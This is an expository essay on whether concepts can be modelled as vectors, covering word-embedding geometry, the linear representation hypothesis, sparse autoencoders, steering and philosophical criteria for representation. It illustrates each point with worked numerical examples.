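Typicality is the simplest thing to derive from such a space. Suppose we score birds from 0 to 10 for size and for how readily they fly, with the prototype at (2, 8). A robin at (1, 9) is 1.4 units from the prototype, a goose at (5, 7) is 3.2, and a penguin at (6, 1) is 8.1. These distances fit the typicality effect, in which people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. Word vectors learned from text also fit people's judgments. *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* (Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) reports correlations of around 0.8 between similarities computed from word vectors and people's ratings, about as high as the agreement between one person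 and another.

This success has a limit, which Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate with even numbers. People find some even numbers more typical than others, though they know that a number is either even or not. So distance can model how people think of even numbers without determining which numbers are even.

Directions can do something that distances can't. In the 1970s David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to x" by completing a parallelogram:

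x = C + B − A

The difference B − A is the step from A to B, and the rule adds that step to C. Word2vec made the rule famous in 2013, because subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen".

The usual way of scoring this test overstates how well the vectors capture analogies. Suppose that "man" is at (1, 2), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (8, 2) and "queen" at (9, 4). The rule gives (8, 3), which is 1.4 units from "queen" but only 1 unit from "king". Testers normally exclude the three input words from the candidates, which leaves "queen" as the nearest. But "queen" is also the nearest other word to "king", so one could have found it without using "man" or "woman". The linguist Tal Linzen raised problems of this sort in 2016. A high score may show only that the answer is near C (here "king"), and not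 that the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, which counts a success only when the right word is the closest in the whole vocabulary. Vectors built from Wikipedia still form many parallelograms under this test, though accuracy varies with the kind of relation. The parallelogram rule is also doubtful as an account of how people draw analogies. Piantadosi and colleagues concede that other geometric comparisons match human analogies better, but they need only the weaker claim that a vector space can support analogies in some way.

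### Where the geometry comes from

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that training word2vec amounts, roughly, to factorising a table of word co-occurrences. The entry in the table for words *i* and *j* is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = log [ P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*)) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. If each word has a probability of one in a thousand, they would occur together by chance one time in a million. If they actually occur together one time in 100,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. The word "dog" occurs near "the" more often than near "bark", but its PMI with "bark" is higher because "the" occurs often near most words.

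Factorising the table means finding a short vector for each word so that the dot product of any two vectors is close to the corresponding entry. A table for 10,000 words has 100 million entries, while vectors of 300 numbers for the same words contain only 3 million. The factorisation therefore has to rely on regularities in the table, above all that some words have similar rows. Words with similar rows need not occur together. In a toy table from Günther and colleagues, "physician" and "doctor" never occur together, but their cosine is 0.995 because both occur near "patient", "hospital" and "medicine".

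The same table explains the parallelograms. Suppose that "beard" is five times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also five times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Suppose that the two ratios agree in this way for every other word *w*:

P(*w* | king) / P(*w* | queen) = P(*w* | man) / P(*w* | woman)

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so the row for "king" minus the row for "queen" equals the row for "man" minus the row for "woman". Rearranged, this is the parallelogram rule. Korchinski and colleagues show how such ratios could arise if each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and each attribute independently affects the surrounding words. Their model also explains why the parallelograms remain when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", from the text, an earlier result that was rather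 surprising.

Matthieu Wyart, who co-wrote that paper, has since extended the approach to taxonomies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. These relations form a tree, and they found that the association between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of steps. The curve gives about 0.17 for bird and fish, which are two steps apart by way of animal, and about 0.014 for bird and flower, which are four steps apart.

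Nava and Wyart assume that association is positive and declines with distance in the tree. They prove that, apart from one pattern that reflects only how general a word is, the strongest contrast among the vectors must then separate the largest branches, here plants from animals. Weaker contrasts separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this arrangement in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to convert its last activation into probabilities for tokens. The match was much closer than when they shuffled the words.

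### Does a statistical origin debunk the theory?

Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model, but that its usefulness does not explain it, because counts of word pairs are enough to produce it. A sceptic might go further and say that if the positions of the vectors for "bird" and "animal" come from which words people write near each other, the model may have only statistical associations and no concepts.

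An origin in word counts does not by itself disqualify something from being a concept. Someone could reconstruct a rough map of a country from railway timetables, since trains between distant towns usually take longer. It would still be a map if people could find their way with it. Timetables depend on where the towns are, and word counts similarly depend on what the words are about. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard's example of a hiking trip. People use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they come across the things themselves together. People also learn from statistical regularities, so an argument that disqualified everything learned this way would probably disqualify many human concepts.

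The geometry is only loosely linked to the world, however, because it reflects what people write about, whether or not those things exist. Ramidi and Scharp note that the vector for "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese.

A neat taxonomy inside a language model is poor evidence that the model has a special mechanism for handling general and specific concepts, or that it infers from something's being an owl that it is an animal, because a table of counts produces nearly the same taxonomy without inferring anything. Better evidence would show that the model uses the positions of concepts in this taxonomy to draw conclusions. The statistical explanation is also incomplete for language models. It applies directly to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart tested only words with one relevant meaning, so they leave open how a transformer arranges its activations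 for words in context.

### Asymmetric similarity and the pet fish

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but judgments of similarity can depend on the order. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. If similarity were simply distance, or the cosine of an angle, the two judgments would have to be equal.

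Vectors can still produce the asymmetry if similarity is computed differently. Suppose the entries record how much someone knows about two aspects of each country, and that North Korea is (2, 0) and China is (2, 6). Let the similarity of **a** to **b** be (**a** · **b**) / (**a** · **a**), which measures how much of what the person knows about the first country is also true of the second. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4/4, or 1, and that of China to North Korea is 4/40, or 0.1. This is close to Tversky's explanation that people give more weight to the distinctive features of whichever thing they are asked about first.

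The reply works, but it leaves the theory with less content. With enough dimensions and a free choice of what to compute, vectors can reproduce almost any pattern of judgments. Piantadosi and colleagues even count it as an advantage that simple systems can imitate any other computation. If "concepts are vectors" means only that vectors are a suitable format for concepts, it is hard to see what could refute it. The claim is bolder and more informative if it means that closeness in the space is what makes two concepts similar, but Tversky's results count against the simplest version of that view.

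A guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish, though it is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised this kind of difficulty for prototypes in 1981, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore emphasized it. Suppose we score animals from 0 to 10 for size, for living indoors and for swimming. The typical pet is a dog at (5, 9, 1), and the typical fish is a trout at (5, 0, 10). The point halfway between them is (5, 4.5, 5.5). A guppy at (1, 9, 10) is 7.5 units from that point, while the dog and the trout are each 6.4 units away. If the halfway point were the prototype of a pet fish, the dog and the trout would both be better examples of a pet fish than the guppy. Fodor argued that the content of a complex thought depends on the contents of the concepts in it. Since prototypes do not combine in that way, he concluded that concepts are not prototypes.

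The theory doesn't require averaging, which is a crude way to combine concepts. In Gärdenfors's account, "pet" modifies "fish", so it can replace the trout's score for living indoors with the dog's and keep the trout's score for swimming. This gives 9 and 10, the same as for the guppy. The small size of a pet fish has to come from knowing what people keep in tanks. A language model doesn't average either, since it computes the activation at "fish" from the words that came before. Both replies avoid the bad prediction, but they move the explanation from the positions of the two concepts to the process that combines them. Fodor could fairly answer that this process was what he wanted explained. Piantadosi and colleagues listed combining concepts among the tasks that the most advanced models still struggled with in 2024.

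### Comparing one thinker's space with another's

Fodor and Lepore also objected that Churchland's theory doesn't explain what it means for two people to share a concept. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues recount the dispute in a supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. If a concept's content is its position in a space, two people have the same concept only if they have the same space. But no two brains have the same neurons with the same connections. To say that two people's concepts of a dog occupy the same position, we would first have to know that the dimensions of their spaces mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

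Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied on Churchland's behalf that one should compare the distances between positions instead of the positions themselves. A rotation shows why this helps. Take three vectors of length 5 and turn each through about 53 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
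| cat | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| car | (4, −3) | (4.8, 1.4) |

Every coordinate has changed, but the cosine is still 24/25, or 0.96, for dog and cat, 0.28 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car. Two systems could therefore have no coordinates in common and still have exactly the same similarities between concepts. Laakso and Cottrell found similar patterns of distance in small neural networks that had learned the same task, even when the networks received their input in different codes and had different numbers of internal units. Churchland considered this a decisive answer, because he thought only similarity of content was needed and patterns of distance could supply it.

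Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had missed the point. They had always accepted that one could measure how similar two geometries are, but had asked whether similar geometries have similar meanings. One person might represent dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs would have the same position in both spaces, but the two people would think quite different things about them.

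This reply looks strongest when a space has few dimensions and few items. With thousands of concepts, a geometry about size and speed is much less likely to match one about usefulness and furriness by accident. But a match can have other causes. Dujmović and colleagues trained networks to classify images that each contained a single pixel that gave away the image's class. The networks came to rely on the pixel and failed without it. The researchers then compared them with the visual cortex of macaques, using representational similarity analysis, the standard successor to Laakso and Cottrell's method. When the pixels' positions had a suitable geometry, these networks matched the macaques' visual cortex as well as networks that had learned from natural images did, even though they were responding to the pixel and the cortex was responding to objects.

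### Do all models converge on one geometry?

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that had learned the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that neural networks are becoming more alike even when they learn from different kinds of data. To compare a language model with a vision model, researchers give the language model captions and the vision model the matching pictures, then check whether both arrange the items in the same way. Huh and colleagues found that the arrangements matched more closely in larger models. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

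The PMI table offers a reason why this might happen. If texts and pictures were both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, they would yield the same table, and systems that factorised it would have the same geometry, apart from a rotation. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing and many pictures don't record events at all, but they accept that the geometries are similar and review evidence for it. Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's categories to a language model's words using only the geometry inside each, with no labelled examples. They correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the pictures in a standard set, where guessing would give 10 per cent. This partly answers Fodor and Lepore, because it suggests that the pattern of distances is often distinctive enough to match positions in one space to positions in another.

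The claim that models are converging is less well supported. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures inflate similarity scores for large models. Unrelated representations can get a high score when the vectors are long and the items few. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole analysis many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced.

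They applied this to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. On one common measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure takes the ten nearest neighbours of each item in both models and calculates the share that are the same, which would be about 1 per cent by chance. On this measure, the correlation hardly changed, staying near 0.85. More able language models matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, an idea they name after Plato's student Aristotle.

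Others dispute how to read this result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global.

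Shared neighbourhoods might be enough for models to group things in the same way, since grouping depends mainly on what is near what. They would not be enough for analogies by the parallelogram rule, which depends on the lengths and directions of the steps between words. Two models that share only neighbourhoods could both place "king" near "queen", while the step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman" in only one of them.

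Even complete agreement would not show that the models had found the real structure of the world. Ramidi and Scharp point out that people may describe a 10°C day as twice as hot as a 5°C day, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 50° and 41°, do not have that ratio. Models that learned from such descriptions could share a structure that comes from how people measure heat. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, more basically, that convergence does not determine what the representations are about. To determine that, it proposes examining how a system uses a representation to carry out a task.

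## Concepts as directions inside a trained model

Two models may arrange their vectors in the same way, but this does not tell us where in either model to look for a particular concept. Most researchers who examine trained models look for a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that an activation **h** is roughly a weighted sum:

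**h** ≈ **b** + *x*₁**d**₁ + *x*₂**d**₂ + … + *x*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is the direction for one feature, and each *x* measures how strongly that feature is present. A feature is a property of the text, such as being about royalty. Suppose **b** is zero, the direction for royal is (1, 0) and the direction for feminine is (0, 1). The activation at "queen" might then be (3, 2), and the activation at "king" (3, 0). Real activations have thousands of entries, and the hypothesis is that each activation is a sum of many such terms, with most of the *x* values at zero for any given text.

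The idea has spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

### Difference vectors, probes and steering

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch pointed out in 2024 that "gender is a direction" can mean three things. The first is that the steps from the masculine to the feminine word in pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" are parallel. The second is that a linear probe works, so the dot product of an activation with some fixed vector measures how strongly the text calls for a feminine word. The third is that steering works, so adding some vector to the activation makes "queen" more likely than "king" without affecting anything else, such as whether the next word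 is English or French.

In the last layer, the first two are closely related. The model stores an output vector for every token, and the probability it gives a token depends on the dot product of that vector with the final activation. It follows that

log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = **h** · (**queen** − **king**)

The difference vector is therefore a probe. If the dot product is 2, the model makes "queen" about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as "king".

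Steering one concept without affecting another usually requires a vector other than the concept's difference vector. Suppose the difference vector for gender is (2, 1) and the one for English to French is (2, −1). Adding (2, 1) to the activation raises the log-odds of a feminine word by 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, but it also raises the log-odds of a French word by 2×2 − 1×1 = 3. Adding (0.5, 1) raises the log-odds of a feminine word by 2 and leaves those of a French word unchanged.

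Park and his colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable in this sense, since there are words for all four combinations: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The researchers then look for a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. The ordinary angle depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can change the coordinates of the output vectors and make a compensating change to the activations without changing the probability the model gives any token. In the example, halving the first coordinate of every output vector and doubling the first coordinate of every activation leaves all the dot products unchanged, but it turns the two difference vectors, whose cosine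 was 0.6, into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the concrete version that Park and his colleagues used:

⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ **v**

Cov(γ) is a table of how much output vectors vary in each dimension across the whole vocabulary, and how much the dimensions vary together. If the variance in the example is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the product of the vectors for gender and language is (2×2)/4 + (1×−1)/1 = 0. Multiplying the gender vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives (0.5, 1), the steering vector that did not change language. The same geometry therefore connects difference vectors, probes and steering.

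The result is elegant but narrow. Lee and colleagues note that the proof applies only to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nguyen and Leng add that the method needs pairs of single tokens. No single token makes "The earth is flat" untruthful, so truthfulness has no such pairs. Even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, since it could represent a change of gender, a change from k-words to q-words, or a step down in a pack of cards. Park and colleagues also reported that separable concepts were close to perpendicular in a Llama 2 model, but later work weakened this evidence by showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular too.

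*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation of why training produces directions at all. It proves a theorem about an idealised case in which hidden concepts with discrete values generate the text and the model learns to predict it perfectly. Under some further conditions, the model's final activation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the probabilities of those concepts given the text. This would explain why difference vectors, probes and steering all work. But the theorem assumes that concepts lie behind the text, and it does not settle whether a model that encodes them linearly thereby has them.

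### Categories and hierarchies

Unlike "king", "mammal" has no opposite. In a later paper, Park, Choe, Veitch and Yibo Jiang therefore gave such concepts their own vectors, and represented a category with several mutually exclusive members, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a shape with a corner for each. They also proposed that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. For example, animal could be (3, 0), mammal (3, 2) and bird (3, −2). The step from animal to mammal is then (0, 2), and moving from bird to mammal changes only the second number, so it does not make anything more or less of an animal.

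They found cosines near zero in the output vectors of real models, as the rule predicts. Lee and colleagues are unconvinced by the comparison that replaces the vector for animal with a random one. Subtracting a random vector from an unrelated one of the same length always gives a difference that points partly away from the random vector, with a cosine of about −0.7, so this comparison could hardly have come out differently. Nava and Wyart, who traced such hierarchies to word co-occurrence, agree that the geometry is real but argue that it need not come from exactly perpendicular directions.

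In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the middle layers and included names longer than one token. For prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's computation from "Osaka" to "Japan" with a linear map, then used the map to derive a direction for being part of Japan. To classify a name, they picked the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the name's activation. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, such as places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as those in Asia and Africa.

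Across four models and five subjects, this picked the right parent between 53 and 98 per cent of the time. The relevant information took up about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Places and people used different dimensions, but the arrangement within them was similar. This is better evidence for linear hierarchies than a few perpendicular vectors, because the maps worked on branches that were not used to fit them. However, the directions were not always consistent with one another. In one model they correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, but then put them among the fish. The researchers had kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the mistake was probably in the estimated directions.

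### More features than dimensions

Superposition is storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. If all features needed directions at right angles to one another, a model whose activations have 4,096 entries could store at most 4,096 features, which seems too few for everything in a text that helps predict what comes next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use superposition and can compute with features while they are stored this way.

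An example with three features in two dimensions shows how it works. The features' directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the activation, with any negative result replaced by zero.

| Active features | Activation | Dot products | After cutting negatives |
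|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. When two features are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme is worthwhile only if features are sparse, that is, usually inactive. If each of the three is active in one text in a hundred, independently of the others, about 99 per cent of the texts with any active feature have exactly one.

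Overlap is a much smaller problem in a large space. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in magnitude, so they are within about a degree of perpendicular. If a hundred other features are active at strength 1, their contributions to a reading partly cancel and typically add up to about √100/64, or 0.16, so a feature active at strength 1 would still stand out. With four thousand others active, the interference would be about as large as the feature itself.

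Superposition makes it hard to find a model's concepts by inspection. A single entry of an activation vector may combine small contributions from thousands of features, and nobody knows in advance which directions represent those features.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find the directions. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one layer.
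2. Multiply each activation by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, perhaps 100,000, and replace the negative ones with zero.
3. Use the numbers as weights in a sum of 100,000 learned directions, known together as the dictionary.
4. Compare this sum with the original activation and compute the loss, which is the squared length of the error plus a penalty, λ, for each weight that isn't zero. In practice a smoother function replaces the count.
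5. Adjust the matrix and the dictionary to lower the loss, and repeat.
6. Afterwards, collect the texts on which a direction has its largest weights, and give the direction a label that fits them.

The penalty makes the network reconstruct each activation from few directions, which fits the sparsity of features. It also affects which directions the network finds. Suppose two directions reproduce an activation exactly, a single compromise direction leaves a squared error of 0.05, and each direction used adds λ to the loss. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the exact version and 0.15 for the compromise, so training favors the compromise. If λ is 0.02, the losses are 0.04 and 0.07, and training favors the exact version. Researchers choose λ, so they partly decide how fine-grained the dictionary's directions are.

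The method finds many directions that people can interpret, from one for words beginning with "w" in a very small model to Anthropic's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the set it finds varies from run to run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 directions, only 30 per cent were shared across runs.

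A larger dictionary also tends to split a feature into several narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues broke single directions into parts, rewriting a direction for Einstein as a sum of directions for scientist, Germany and famous person.

This instability comes from the autoencoders, since the language model's weights stay the same throughout. A feature that appears in every run may well reflect something in the model. But an entry in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself represents Einstein as a unit, because another run or dictionary size might divide the same activations differently.

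### Days of the week in a circle

Some concepts don't seem to fit on a line. If the days from Monday to Sunday lay along a single direction, Monday and Sunday would be the furthest apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. If they were evenly spaced around a circle, the two would be neighbors, and moving forward two days would always be a turn of about 103 degrees.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary directions that had high cosine similarity with one another. In some groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around a circle. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. A feature for latitude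 and longitude might split into independent parts, and a feature for dog breeds might split into parts that never occur together, because a dog is usually of only one breed. The weekday circle came close to meeting this definition of irreducibility.

They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar problems about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. To test whether the circle affected the answers, they moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a problem about that other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would give,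 so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can use it.

A circle lies in a plane, so it is compatible with a looser version of the hypothesis in which a feature can have several dimensions. In 2025 researchers also reported that models place numbers along a helix, and Alexander Modell and colleagues proposed a general theory of such curved shapes, or manifolds. A straight line between two points on a manifold can pass through points that correspond to nothing. For example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is near the centre of the circle, far from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

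Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" gave an activation slightly closer to Tuesday's, which is some evidence that the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle stand for times between the two days. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

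They reproduced the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. As the wording changed from "usually on Monday" to "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", most activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days, instead of moving into the gap between them.

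Ordinary text gave the same result after the researchers removed the effect of context. They took tens of thousands of excerpts that ended in a day of the week, substituted each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The resulting activations formed seven clusters with little between them. However, the researchers tested only one concept, and the names of the days are already discrete, so colours or temperatures might give a different result.

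### How reliable steering is

People often take successful steering as the best evidence that a direction corresponds to a concept, but how well steering works varies a good deal from case to case. Sakata and colleagues tried to change a model's answer by subtracting the direction for one parent and adding the direction for another, and counted a success whenever the new parent became more probable than the old. They could turn the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player, but couldn't turn the basketball player LeBron James into a tennis player. The success rate ranged from 12 to 75 per cent, depending on the model and the subject.

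Some directions identified concepts well but were poor at steering the model. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for kinds of organism identified the right parent 80 per cent of the time but changed the answer only 12 per cent of the time. Results also depended heavily on how a direction was estimated. For people's occupations in Llama 3.1 8B, directions from linear maps had a success rate of 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for directions found by averaging the activations of everyone in an occupation.

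The effect of steering also depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was much smoother. An earlier study had steered at that late layer and found smooth changes, which had seemed to show that the circle was continuous. Steering strength is hard to compare across studies too. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that some methods rescale their vectors before adding them and others don't, so adding "three times the vector" can mean quite different things.

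If a researcher fails to steer a model with a concept's direction, that is weak evidence that the model has no such direction, since the researcher may have estimated it badly or chosen the wrong layer. Smooth steering at one layer is also weak evidence that the concept itself varies smoothly.

### One hypothesis or many

Successful probes support the linear representation hypothesis and the circles count against it, but Lee and colleagues argue that whether it is true isn't yet a well-defined question. In the strong version, models represent all their features as single directions, and the circles are counterexamples. In the weak version, models represent some features this way, and nothing could refute this because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they had in mind.

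They propose that any claim should specify a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a set of texts. The claim is then that some linear function of the activations at that location predicts the feature on those texts with an error below a stated tolerance. That the model uses this information is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

Whether a model represents a concept linearly can depend on how the concept is defined. Early probes of Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, identified whether each square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99 per cent. One can work out a piece's colour from its owner and whose turn it is, but not by adding the two. "Mine" means black on one turn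 and white on the next, so a linear representation of ownership isn't a linear representation of colour.

The choice of texts matters just as much. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. In two language models, relations such as country to capital were linear, but company to chief executive was not, apparently because those pairs appeared together less often in the training text.

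This proposal makes claims testable, but a concept is supposed to recur in many thoughts, and a direction that works for one set of sentences at one layer may not recur that widely. To support a claim about a concept, researchers would need a series of such results in which the same direction works for headlines, recipes and questions. The survey's formula lets them state how far the series extends.

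Yao and colleagues go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, while a probe is a function from activations to numbers. The two behave differently when the coordinates change, although researchers often treat them as the same direction because both are lists of the same length. Suppose both are (1, 1) and we halve the first coordinate of every activation. The steering vector becomes (0.5, 1), but the probe has to become (2, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

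Yao and colleagues think researchers should state the geometry they assume in such comparisons, but they don't consider the comparisons meaningless. They also grant that the angles in a particular trained model are real facts about that model. To attribute those angles to anything more general, researchers have to show that they remain stable across training runs, and few do.

### What "the model's concept of Monday" could name

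"The concept of Monday" could refer to a direction, such as the one a probe for Monday uses, or to a region, perhaps the neighbourhood of Monday's activations in which Gupta and colleagues found that small changes made little difference to the output. If we treat the whole weekday circle as the unit, the concept of a weekday is a manifold and Monday is a place on it. The phrase could also refer to a circuit, meaning the components that compute which day a text mentions and use the result to work out, for instance, which day comes two days later.

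Whether a direction, a region or a circuit is the best candidate for a concept depends on one's theory of concepts. For Fodor, a concept is a mental symbol with the right lawful connection to the world, and a direction or a region might serve as the symbol. If having a concept requires drawing the right inferences, as Peacocke and Brandom hold, neither is enough. GPT-2 has Monday in its proper place on the circle of days but can't correctly output the day that comes two days later. On Peacocke and Brandom's view, the best candidate is a circuit, or a direction together with the circuits that use it. A circuit that only adds days would still not be enough, since someone with the concept of Monday can also think that the shop is closed on Mondays.

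A researcher's label for a direction is a guess about what a set of texts has in common, so it doesn't establish what the direction represents. The texts that activate a direction most strongly may all contain "Monday", which is consistent with the labels "Monday", "the English word 'Monday'", "the start of the working week" and "the date line of a news report". A label may also credit the model with a distinction it doesn't make. Labelling the gap between Monday and Tuesday on the circle "Monday night" would have described the calendar, not the model. To choose between labels, researchers need texts that fit some of them but not others, such as "lundi", "the day after Sunday", or a sentence about someone whose surname is Monday.

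## When an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it

Even a correct label for a direction describes only what the direction correlates with. The width of a tree's rings correlates with past rainfall, but nobody thinks the tree has a concept of rain. People who say that a language model has "mere statistical associations" where a person has concepts usually have this kind of contrast in mind. Their objection must be that the model's states do nothing more than correlate with things, since a person's concept of a dog also has to correlate with dogs to be useful. We therefore need to know what more a representation does.

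Machine learning researchers rarely ask whether an internal state represents something or merely correlates with it, because they call almost any state between a model's input and output a representation. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that this usage makes it trivial to say that models have representations.

### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed stricter conditions in 2023. An internal state represents a property of the input if

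1. the state carries information about the property,
2. the system uses that information to perform a task, and
3. the state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The first condition has an exact measure, called mutual information:

I(R, X) = H(X) − H(X | R)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state R. Suppose that half of all sentences have plural subjects, and that R has two possible values and matches the subject's number nine times out of ten. The uncertainty about the subject's number is 1 bit without R and about 0.47 bits with it, so R carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number. Mutual information is symmetric, so the subject's number also carries about 0.53 bits of information about R, even though it doesn't represent R.

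Yetman's example of a street map shows why use matters. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink the printer had in stock. A driver who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets, and someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses neither kind of information. To test whether a system uses a state to represent X, one can change the state and see whether the system's behaviour changes in the way that a change in X would call for.

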